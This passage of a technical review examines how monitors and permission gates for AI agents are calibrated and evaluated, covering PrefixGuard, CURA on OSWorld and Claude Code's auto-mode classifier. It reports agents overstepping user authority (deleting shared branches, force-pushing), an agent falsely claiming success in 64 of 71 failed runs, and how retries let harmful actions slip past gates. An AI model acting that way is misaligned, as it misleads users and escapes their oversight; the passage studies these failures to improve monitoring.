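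Small samples can still separate very different signals. In the example of 10,000 agent actions, signal A caught 12 of 20 harmful mispredictions within the 1% budget and signal B caught 1. The exact intervals, 36% to 81% for A and 0.1% to 25% for B, don't overlap. But 20 cases would be far too few to choose between signals that catch 60% and 70%.

### Comparing two signals on the same tasks

Testing both signals on the same cases makes a comparison more precise, because cases that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference. Suppose two signals are tested on 100 harmful actions. Both signals catch the same 50, only the first catches another 15, only the second catches another 5, and neither catches the other 30. The first signal's detection rate is 10 percentage points higher. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 6.9 points, so the difference could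 be chance. The paired standard error depends only on the 20 cases where the signals disagree and is 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

That calculation requires independent cases. If an agent attempted each task several times, the evaluator can resample whole tasks instead:

1. Lock both thresholds and record which bad cases each signal catches.
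2. Draw tasks at random with replacement, as many as there are in the test. Whenever a task is drawn, include all its attempts and both signals' results on them.
3. Calculate the difference between the two detection rates in this resample.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Resampling single steps or attempts treats ten attempts at one task as ten independent pieces of evidence, which usually makes the interval too narrow. The same applies to larger groups of related cases. For the high-stakes prompts, Gao resampled whole medical specialties.

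On AgentDojo, the combined monitor caught one fewer case than the text monitor at the 5% budget. Using 5,000 resamples, Gao estimated the difference at −2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −7.9 to 0. The interval comes entirely from a single case that only the text monitor caught. That case is absent from about 36% of resamples, where the difference is zero, and appears one to three times in nearly all the others. Three copies among 38 cases give a difference of −7.9 points, the lower end of the interval.

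At the 10% budget, the two monitors caught the same cases. Every bootstrap resample therefore gives a difference of zero, and the interval has no width, just as the standard error for 0 of 38 is zero. The monitors could still differ on new cases. By the exact calculation, zero disagreements in 38 cases are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 9.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow for paired comparisons in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results.

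Resampling only the test data leaves out the uncertainty in the thresholds. With a few dozen calibration cases, another set could have produced quite a different threshold and a different detection rate. To compare two whole procedures, including calibration, an evaluator should also resample the calibration tasks and reset the thresholds each time.

### PrefixGuard's threshold

PrefixGuard, the monitor that predicts from an agent's log whether a run will fail, had far more data. Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on between 6,047 and 34,397 runs from each of four benchmarks. These include WebArena, where agents use websites, and TerminalBench, where they type commands.

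The monitor records each step's action, tool, arguments and result. It represents this record by its words and word pairs, then estimates the probability that it belongs to each of 16 or 32 event types learned during training. A small recurrent neural network keeps a running summary of these events. After every step, it estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. The scoring doesn't use a language model.

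Any step can raise an alarm, so Huang and colleagues calibrate on the highest score in each successful run. They sort these maxima from lowest to highest and put the threshold just above the $k$-th, where $k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$ for $n$ successful calibration runs and a false-alarm budget of 10%. WebArena has 136 successful calibration runs, so $k$ is 124, and at most 12 of those runs can raise an alarm.

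This guarantee is weaker than Gao's. It keeps the false-alarm rate within 10% on average over possible calibration sets, but with 136 runs, a particular threshold has about a 39% chance of exceeding that rate. For 95% confidence of staying within 10%, the threshold would have to be the eighth-highest score instead of the thirteenth. The weaker guarantee also needs fewer cases: 9 for a budget of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Under this rule, the web-agent gate's 23 cases would have been enough to set a threshold even for the 5% budget. The rule is better suited to an operator who recalibrates often and cares about the average burden than to one who sets a threshold once and keeps it.

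On $\tau^2$-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the average realised false-alarm rate ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%, depending on how far ahead the monitor predicted. All 18 trained versions went over 10%. This may not be systematic, because they shared the same calibration and test runs, and one unlucky split could have raised all 18 rates.

### High detection just before the end

PrefixGuard's average detection rate was 56% to 93%, depending on the benchmark. Some simpler methods caught more failed runs. One of them, based on principal component analysis (PCA), learns the usual mix of activities in successful runs and raises an alarm when a run departs from it. It caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks.

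But these alarms came very late. The table shows the share of failed runs caught, then the average share of the run remaining at the first alarm, with missed runs counted as zero.

| Benchmark | PrefixGuard, failure within 3 steps | PrefixGuard, failure at any point | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51%, 3.5% left | 66%, 40.1% left | 41%, 2.9% left |
| $\tau^2$-Bench | 99.7%, 16.5% left | 88%, 55.3% left | 100%, 8.2% left |
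| SkillsBench | 74%, 5.9% left | 70%, 56.0% left | 100%, 6.3% left |
| TerminalBench | 96%, 22.4% left | 88%, 62.3% left | 100%, 4.2% left |

A typical run on $\tau^2$-Bench has about 16 steps, so the PCA alarms came roughly one step before the end. That may be early enough to stop an agent from submitting a bad answer, but not to prevent damage done halfway through. PrefixGuard's own alarms were about as late on WebArena and SkillsBench when it predicted only three steps ahead. The version trained to predict failure at any point raised alarms much earlier.

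### When harmless runs share the top score

Huang and colleagues also built a finite-state monitor from the same events so that people could inspect how it works. Each event moves the monitor to another state or leaves it in the same one. Each state has a single risk score, based on how often calibration runs in that state were about to fail, so a monitor with 10 states can give at most 10 different scores. The average number of states ranged from 5 to 32, depending on the benchmark and the horizon.

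On WebArena, none of the finite-state versions raised any alarms. Only 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs were allowed to raise an alarm, but each version's riskiest state appeared in at least 15 of them, and in one version it appeared in 62. The threshold therefore had to be higher than any score the monitor could give. Yet these versions ranked risky moments nearly as well as the neural network, keeping 90% to 97% of its area under the precision-recall curve. The network could use the same budget because it gave almost every successful run a different maximum score.

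A rival design that Huang and colleagues trained directly with at most 8, 16, 32 or 64 states had the same problem. Of its 48 trained versions, 25 never raised an alarm on the test runs, including all 12 on WebArena. Averages that include these versions understate both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate of the others. On SkillsBench with 32 states, the three versions averaged a 19% detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, but one of them raised no alarms. The other two averaged about 28% detection at 8% false alarms.

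If a share $\phi$ of harmless cases have the highest possible score, any threshold that raises alarms has a false-alarm rate of at least $\phi$. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this minimum rate the saturation floor in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. A gate with a smaller false-alarm budget has no usable threshold.

For example, suppose an agent rates its uncertainty as 8, 9 or 10. Of 1,000 harmless actions, 30 are rated 10, 50 are rated 9 and 920 are rated 8. Of 20 harmful actions, 12 are rated 10, 4 are rated 9 and 4 are rated 8. The AUROC is 0.872, but the gate has only four operating points.

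| Alarm if the rating is | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 (never) | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 3% | 60% |
| 9 or 10 | 8% | 80% |
| 8, 9 or 10 (always) | 100% | 100% |

The gate's lowest nonzero false-alarm rate is 3%, so with a budget of 1% it can't raise any alarms. More calibration data would not change that.

### Straight lines, random draws and rounding

An ROC curve drawn with straight lines hides this gap. The line between the first two points in the table passes through a detection rate of 20% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and many programs would report that figure, although no threshold achieves it. The partial AUC under this line, up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, also implies an average detection rate of 10%, but the gate's real detection rate is zero at any budget in that range. Evaluators should therefore report the best achievable point within the budget instead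 of interpolating.

The gate can achieve the interpolated point by breaking ties at random. If it stops a randomly chosen third of the actions rated 10, its false-alarm rate is 1% and its detection rate 20%, on average. This is valid, but it treats identical actions differently for no reason. An agent can also defeat it by accident. If the agent proposes the same harmful action, rated 10, three times with a new draw each time, the action gets past the gate at least once with a probability of 96%. Breaking ties with a second signal makes more sense, since that signal may help identify which tied actions are harmful.

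When scores are tied, it also matters whether a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm. The certificate of Tong and colleagues holds for tied scores only if alarms require a score strictly above the threshold. Applied to the 1,000 harmless ratings with a 1% budget, their rule gives a threshold of 10, because 30 of the ratings are 10. If only higher ratings raise an alarm, the gate never raises one, but if a rating of 10 also does, the false-alarm rate is 3%. Gao originally recorded the comparison that counts scores equal to the threshold as alarms, and later corrected it. The correction changed no results because no test score equaled a threshold.

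Huang and colleagues' gate raises an alarm when a score is equal to or above the threshold, so they exclude ties by moving the threshold up to the next number the computer can represent. For a score near 0.88, that step is about 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic. But the code for the directly trained finite-state monitors originally compared scores in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about seven digits. Rounding erased the step, so the threshold again equaled the tied score and every run with that score raised an alarm. This inflated both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate of several versions. The count of 25 silent versions comes from the corrected comparison.

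A score with more distinct values can prevent the problem. On SkillsBench, Huang and colleagues made PrefixGuard's rule for merging similar states stricter, which raised the number of states from about 13 to between 80 and 158, depending on the horizon. The number of silent versions fell from 13 of 24 to 1, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed by less than 0.03. But more states are not always enough, since the directly trained monitors on WebArena were still silent with 64 states.

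## Computer-use agents: equal AUROC, different detection within the budget

Failing agents tend to run longer and write more than successful ones, so a token count predicts failure fairly well. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared such counts with a fuller monitor, also called CURA, for an agent that operates a desktop computer. At the end of a run, the monitor's AUROC was not significantly higher than the token count's. But during the run, with a false-alarm budget of 20%, the monitor's alarm caught 43 of 71 failures, compared with 27 for an alarm based on tokens.

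### An agent that never admits failure

The agent worked on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses desktop programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. For each task, the language model qwen3.7-plus first checked whether the task was possible, then wrote a plan, then carried it out by clicking and typing for up to 100 steps. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. A failure is any score below 0.99 from the benchmark's grader, so the bad cases are unfinished or wrong work, not harmful mispredictions.

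The agent claimed success in 64 of the 71 failed runs. Of the other seven, six reached the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent never declared failure, partly because its instructions tell it that, while carrying out the plan, it should not second-guess the earlier check that the task is possible. Seven impossible tasks passed that check. On four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model with its own instructions, declared failure 142 times on the same benchmark.

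The agent's reasoning often showed that it was in trouble. In one failed run, it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." Phrases like this appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long on average.

### Six signals and a running sum

CURA reads only what the surrounding software can already see, such as screenshots, actions, timings and reasoning text. It updates six signals after every step:

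- the share of the last ten steps in which the agent's reasoning included a phrase like "try again" or "not working"
- how unusual the step's duration, token count, reasoning length and change on screen are, compared with similar steps in successful runs
- how far the next screenshot is from the one that a simple model, trained on successful runs, predicts
- the number of tokens the agent wrote in the step
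- how widely the run has spread its time over different screens
- how new the recent screens are, which lowers the risk score, because a run that stops reaching new screens may be stuck

The screenshot signal resembles the world-model uncertainty scores for agents, but its model is not given the action the agent took. It therefore measures how unusual the next screen is, not whether the action had its expected effect.

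CURA rescales each signal by its usual mean and spread and adds the six together to give the step's risk score, $S_t$. A typical step in a successful run scores about zero. To detect trouble that builds up slowly, CURA uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

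The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. Here is an invented run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score $S_t$ | −1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Running sum $W_t$ | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

If every later step also scores 3.0, the sum grows by 2.5 per step. It passes CURA's threshold for the 20% budget (5.47) at step 6, the one for 10% (16.97) at step 11 and the one for 5% (42.70) at step 21. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long run of ordinary steps doesn't delay a later alarm. Subtracting 0.5 at each step shrinks the sum during ordinary steps, so a single odd step rarely triggers an alarm. For the same reason, CUSUM is a poor way to stop one sudden harmful action.

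### Certifying the threshold on successful runs

A successful run raises a false alarm if its sum reaches the threshold at any step, so the alarm unit is the whole run. CURA sets the threshold with a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which needs no failed runs:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration runs.
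2. At the strictest threshold, count how many of the successful calibration runs raise an alarm.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing that many alarms or fewer if the true false-alarm rate were exactly the budget. This is the same binomial sum as in the rule of Tong and colleagues.
4. If this probability is at most 5%, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop and use the last certified threshold. If even the strictest one fails, the alarm stays off.

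Suppose there are 290 successful calibration runs and the budget is 10%. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would give 29 alarms on average. The chance of 20 or fewer is 4.3%, and the chance of 21 or fewer is 6.6%. The procedure therefore keeps lowering the threshold as long as at most 20 runs raise an alarm.

Testing many thresholds usually increases the risk of a mistake, but the fixed order prevents this. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. The usual alternative, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so with 100 thresholds it would allow only 13 alarms instead of 20.

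For a single threshold, Learn-then-Test gives the same answer as the rule of Tong and colleagues, except for differences caused by the gaps between candidate thresholds. But Learn-then-Test also works for several thresholds at once, and for error rates that do not rise or fall steadily with the threshold, such as the share of alarms that are false. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues jointly set two thresholds for an image classifier. One keeps the classifier from rejecting more than 5% of ordinary images, and the other limits how often its list of possible answers omits the right one.

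CURA's certificate, which is the same kind as Gao's, guarantees with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate on successful runs is within the budget. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it does not cover how many failures the alarm catches or whether a run without an alarm is safe.

To check the certificate, Kumar and colleagues randomly split the successful runs into three parts 200 times. They fitted the signals on one part, set the threshold on another and measured false alarms on the third. The measured rate exceeded the budget in 2.0% of splits at the 5% budget, 4.5% at 10% and 6.5% at 20%. The last figure is slightly above the 5% tolerance, but a measured rate on a small test set can exceed the budget even when the true rate does not.

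They also tried an alarm that works like a gambler betting, at each step, that the run is abnormal. If the run is normal and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten, however long the run lasts. When set to go off at ten times the stake, the alarm had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. It went off earlier than CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

### Detection after the run and during it

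To assess a run at its end, CURA combines eight signals, including total tokens and the number of steps, using weights learned from both failed and successful runs. Its AUROC is 0.828, compared with 0.802 for total tokens alone (p = 0.10). When Kumar and colleagues also reselected the signals and refitted their models within each training split, CURA's AUROC fell to 0.802, the same as for total tokens. AUROC therefore gives little reason to prefer CURA to a token count.

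The next table covers alarms raised during the run. The token alarm is a CUSUM of the token signal alone, and the step alarm goes off when a run reaches 74, 40 or 26 steps, depending on the budget. Each cell gives the share of failures caught, then the realised false-alarm rate.

| Budget | CURA, held-out test | CURA, calibration runs | Token alarm, calibration runs | Step alarm, calibration runs |
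|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24%, 1.9% | 28%, 2.4% | 27%, 2.8% | 18%, 2.8% |
| 10% | 41%, 5.6% | 42%, 6.6% | 34%, 6.9% | 34%, 6.9% |
| 20% | 56%, 14.0% | 61%, 15.9% | 38%, 15.9% | 47%, 14.5% |

The paper's main comparison sets CURA's detection rates on held-out runs against the token alarm's on calibration runs: 0.24 against 0.27 at the 5% budget, 0.41 against 0.34 at 10%, and 0.56 against 0.38 at 20%. The two curves cross between the 5% and 10% budgets. This crossing may come only from using different sets of runs, since results tend to be better on calibration runs than on new ones. When both alarms are compared on calibration runs, CURA catches 20 failures at the 5% budget and the token alarm catches 19, and CURA's lead grows at larger budgets.

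Compared on equal terms, the token alarm detects more failures at a small false-alarm budget and the step alarm detects more at a large one. At a 5% budget, the token alarm catches 19 failures and the step alarm 13. They tie at 24 with a 10% budget, and at 20% the step alarm leads by 33 to 27. Yet for judging finished runs, total tokens have an AUROC of 0.802 and the number of steps only 0.702.

Kumar and colleagues report no significance test for these detection rates. At the 10% budget, CURA catches 30 failures and the token alarm 24. This difference would be significant in a standard paired test only if CURA caught every failure the token alarm caught, plus six more. The gap at 20%, 43 against 27, is much stronger evidence because it would be significant unless the two alarms disagreed on more than about 58 of the 71 failures.

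### A missing token baseline

The token alarm's CUSUM subtracts the usual number of tokens at every step, so a long run of ordinary steps hardly raises it, even though the total token count grows. A simpler alarm, which the paper does not test, would go off when the total passed a fixed limit. Because the total never falls, this alarm would go off in exactly the runs whose final count is above the limit, so it would have the same ROC curve as the total token count, with an AUROC of 0.802.

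If token totals followed normal distributions with equal spread, an alarm with that AUROC would catch about 58% of failures at a 15.9% false-alarm rate. This is close to CURA's 61% and far above the token alarm's 38%. The normal model is only a guess, but CURA's advantage at the 20% budget may come largely from the choice of baseline. However, the simpler alarm might come later in the run, which would make it less useful.

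Length has its own weakness, because its relationship to failure changes with the kind of task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested it on customer-service agents that fail without any error message. Transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A length limit set on airline tasks would therefore be useless or worse on retail tasks. CURA can do without length, since a version with 12 other signals had an AUROC of 0.808.

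Long runs may also just reflect hard tasks. Signals from the feasibility check, such as its duration, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69 before the agent took its first planned action. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how well monitors distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task by the same model. CURA's main results can't show this because they use one run per task.

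### Calling in a stronger model

At the 10% budget, CURA's alarms came a median of 31 steps before the end of the failed runs it caught. The median failed run had 23 steps, so the early warnings come from the longest failures. Raising the budget to 20% reduces the median warning to 19 steps, probably because the looser threshold also catches shorter runs. These figures don't measure whether the alarm came before the mistake.

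To test whether the alarms were useful, Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with the threshold for the 20% budget. When an alarm went off, a stronger model, claude-opus-5, received the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again, at most twice per run. Alarms went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Using the stronger model as the planner from the start on every task also recovered 23.

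Some of these tasks would have succeeded on a second try anyway. Kumar and colleagues say that 13 of the recoveries under each policy are consistent with ordinary variation between reruns. They did not test calling the stronger model at random moments, so the experiment does not show how much the alarm's timing or choice of runs contributed. They estimate that a random 38 of the 70 tasks would have included 12 or 13 of the 23 that the stronger planner recovered. But choosing tasks at random is a different intervention from calling the stronger model at random moments, so this estimate can't replace the missing test.

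Two other studies show why such controls matter. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) rolled failed runs back to an earlier step and retried them. Retrying alone recovered 16% of the runs, while also telling the agent which automatic check it had failed recovered 45%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared robot monitors with alarms at uniformly random times. In recoverable failures, about 73% of the random alarms came too late for a good chance of recovery, and one monitor's alarms were timed no better or worse than the random ones.

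At the threshold for the 20% budget, CURA also flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs. When Kumar and colleagues reran those tasks with the stronger model available to intervene, 38 succeeded again and 8 failed, though in two of the failures it never intervened. Recovering 23 failures and losing 8 successes raised the number of solved tasks from 290 to 305.

This gain of 15 is probably too high, because all 70 failed tasks got another attempt and could succeed by luck, while the 244 successful runs without an alarm kept their recorded results. Even so, calling for help was clearly better than stopping the run at every alarm. With an uncertified threshold that gave a 10% false-alarm rate, stopping would have saved 28% of the tokens but reduced the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%.

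### Quick, quiet failures

At the 10% budget, CURA caught 17 of the 28 failures on multi-program tasks, 2 of 9 in the browser, and none of the 5 in the document editor and media player. The failed runs it missed typically ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident claim of success. CURA raised false alarms on 10.8% of successful runs on multi-program tasks, compared with 6.6% overall.

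In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29. With correct content, the same agent scored 0.99. Kumar and colleagues found nothing in its behaviour that distinguished the two runs. A harmful misprediction could be similarly hard to detect from behaviour, because an agent that expects an action to be harmless has no reason to hesitate or repeat itself.

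Dubey's monitor, which also uses CUSUM, caught far more failures when it had more time to detect them. On one public collection of agent runs, its AUROC was 0.745, but it caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, no better than random alarms. It caught 51% of the failures that lasted at least nine steps after the first mistake and none of those that ended within three. Only 7% of failures lasted at least nine steps, while 61% ended within three. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but it caught 31% of unsafe runs.

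In the main OSWorld runs, token probabilities predicted failure only to the extent that they reflected length. For UI-TARS, the best token-probability measure distinguished false from true claims of success with an AUROC of 0.687, worse than several behavioural signals. Dubey found that removing token probabilities from the monitor left its AUROC unchanged. A language model that judged single screenshots did no better than chance on OSWorld, with an AUROC of 0.497.

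### When the agent changes

When Kumar and colleagues applied the frozen monitor to runs planned by claude-opus-5, the monitor's AUROC was 0.717 and its false-alarm rate tripled. The new planner may not be the only cause, because these runs were apparently second attempts at tasks the original agent had failed, and successful runs on hard tasks are likely to be longer and more erratic than average.

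Thresholds that Gao set for AgentDojo also failed on new tasks, and other monitors' thresholds have been further off. A robot monitor tested by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had a 26.5% false-alarm rate at a threshold meant to give 5%. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model and applied it to another doing similar tasks, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on the second model's healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

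Recalibrating may not be enough if the new agent fails in a different way. UI-TARS tends to repeat itself until it runs out of steps. Kumar and colleagues refitted CURA's combined score to UI-TARS's runs, but the version with the screenshot signal had an AUROC of 0.768, below the 0.784 for token count and run length alone.

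## Claude Code's auto mode: a deployed gate at a 0.4% false-alarm rate

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code in which a language model, instead of the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that this gate has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and misses 17% of dangerous actions. Later tests on other kinds of tasks found much higher rates of both errors.

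The gate gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an action is both dangerous and beyond what the user authorised. It is not an uncertainty signal, and the post reports no AUROC for it. But the post shows how a false-alarm budget works in a product, including what happens after an alarm.

### Which actions the gate checks

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic tuned auto mode's gate to catch two problems it had seen in its own use of the tool. One is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, such as deleting branches on the shared server when asked to "clean up old branches". The other is honest mistakes, where the agent makes a harmful misprediction, such as thinking that a shared resource is only for testing.

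Most actions never reach the classifier:

1. Reading and searching files is always allowed, as are commands that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that permits every shell command.
2. Edits to files inside the project are allowed because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

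The classifier, which originally ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action wrongly, or the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

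### Two stages and two operating points

The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding whether to block the action.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
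| The same as a count | 850 | 40 |
| Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The counts are based on the assumption that nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless. Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 include calls that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among the calls the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

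The second stage can only remove alarms, because it never sees an action that the first stage let through. If it confirms a share $t$ of the genuine alarms and a share $f$ of the false ones, the rates for the whole gate are

$$\text{TPR} = \text{TPR}_1 \cdot t, \qquad \text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1 \cdot f.$$

For the overeager actions, $t$ is 0.83/0.934, or 89%, and $f$ is 0.004/0.085, or about 5%. Even with a perfect second stage, the gate would miss the 6.6% of them that the first stage misses.

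A developer could also reduce false alarms by making the first stage less cautious and dropping the second. Anthropic does not report how this would compare with using both stages. If the first stage's judgements came from normally distributed scores with equal spread for both kinds of action, setting its threshold for a 0.4% false-alarm rate would cut its detection rate to about 59%, compared with 83% for the two stages together. This is a rough guess from a single operating point, but it suggests that the reasoning stage separates the two kinds of action better, rather than only moving the threshold.

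The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It is probably 9 of 52 (17.3%), which has a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole count out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but the post doesn't explain it.

Both miss rates may also be underestimates. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions used to measure them. Those actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

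In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

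### What a false block costs

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked calls would have 0.8 false alarms on average and, if they were independent, a 55% chance of at least one. The first stage alone would cause 17 on average. A gate that ended the session at every alarm would therefore wrongly end more than half of such sessions.

Auto mode avoids this by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Anthropic says a false alarm then usually leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

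OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. The gate reviewed the other 720 and denied 7, about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

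*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block, justified or not. If each checked call had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked calls. If Gusto's sessions are longer than that, its blocks must cluster in a few sessions or its false-alarm rate must be lower.

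Although a single false alarm does little harm, Anthropic may have good reason not to accept more of them. If 20 of every 10,000 checked actions are harmful, the second stage prevents about 808 false alarms and lets through about 2 more harmful actions, so it is worth using only if a harmful action is less than about 390 times as bad as a false block. A deleted production database is surely worse than 390 retries. But harmful actions may be much rarer than this, and at 2 in 10,000 the threshold would be about 3,900 times. False blocks also become more disruptive as they accumulate. With the first stage alone, about one 200-call session in four would reach the limit of 20 blocks through false alarms, and the user would have to answer prompts again.

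Retrying also gives a harmful action more chances to pass. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but the classifier's answers do vary. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports submitting the same 24 unauthorised actions to a later version of the gate three times, and the gate approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

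The limit of three blocks in a row gives only partial protection, because any allowed action resets the count. The limit also no longer ends runs that have no user to ask, as it did in March. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now blocks the action and lets the agent keep working.

### The test with ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for four routine operations tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The goal was always clear, but many requests didn't specify which objects the agent could touch or how much damage a mistake would do. Across all runs, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

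The gate missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the counts behind this figure and reports a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. It also reports that a Claude Opus model labelled the actions and people checked the labels.

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. The published rates imply this breakdown:

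| | Checked by the classifier | Never checked | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Of these, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Miss rate | 70.3% | 100% | 81.0% |
| Authorised actions | 69 | 42 | 111 |
| Of these, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| False-alarm rate | 31.9% | 0% | 19.8% |

Counting the unchecked actions raises the miss rate and lowers the false-alarm rate. The overall figures describe what auto mode as a whole will stop, while the first column describes the classifier. The gap was widest for deleting old files, where the gate missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. The command the agent expected to use was often unavailable, so the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state instead.

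Even on the actions it checked, the classifier did no better than chance, blocking 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones. The problem was therefore poor separation between the two groups rather than a misplaced threshold.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work tested and do not regard the two results as contradictory. Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' ordinary calls, most of which are easy to recognise as harmless. In the independent test, an authorised action and an unauthorised one could differ only in the job number. But two of the four tasks are close to cases among Anthropic's own examples of what the gate should block, namely bulk-deleting branches after a vague request and cancelling a job that the agent picked because its name looked similar.

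### Comparing the gate with people

The gate replaces a human reviewer, so the human's error rate matters as much as the gate's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

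The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). In 800 cases only auto mode stopped the command, in 6 only the tester did, and in 137 both did. Having the testers review everything that auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same.

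The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the gate, so it does not compare them at equal false-alarm budgets. A gate that blocked every command would have had a 100% detection rate. The missing figures might well favour auto mode. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work, so their false-alarm rate can hardly be much above 3%. If the August version of the gate still had a false-alarm rate near 0.4%, it would have fewer misses and fewer false alarms than people do. But the 0.4% was measured on an earlier version doing different work.

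People may also be more careful with their own code than the testers were in a project where nothing was at stake. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action usually looks like a reasonable step towards the user's goal. So the 89% doesn't show that the gate improved after March, when it caught 83% of overeager actions.

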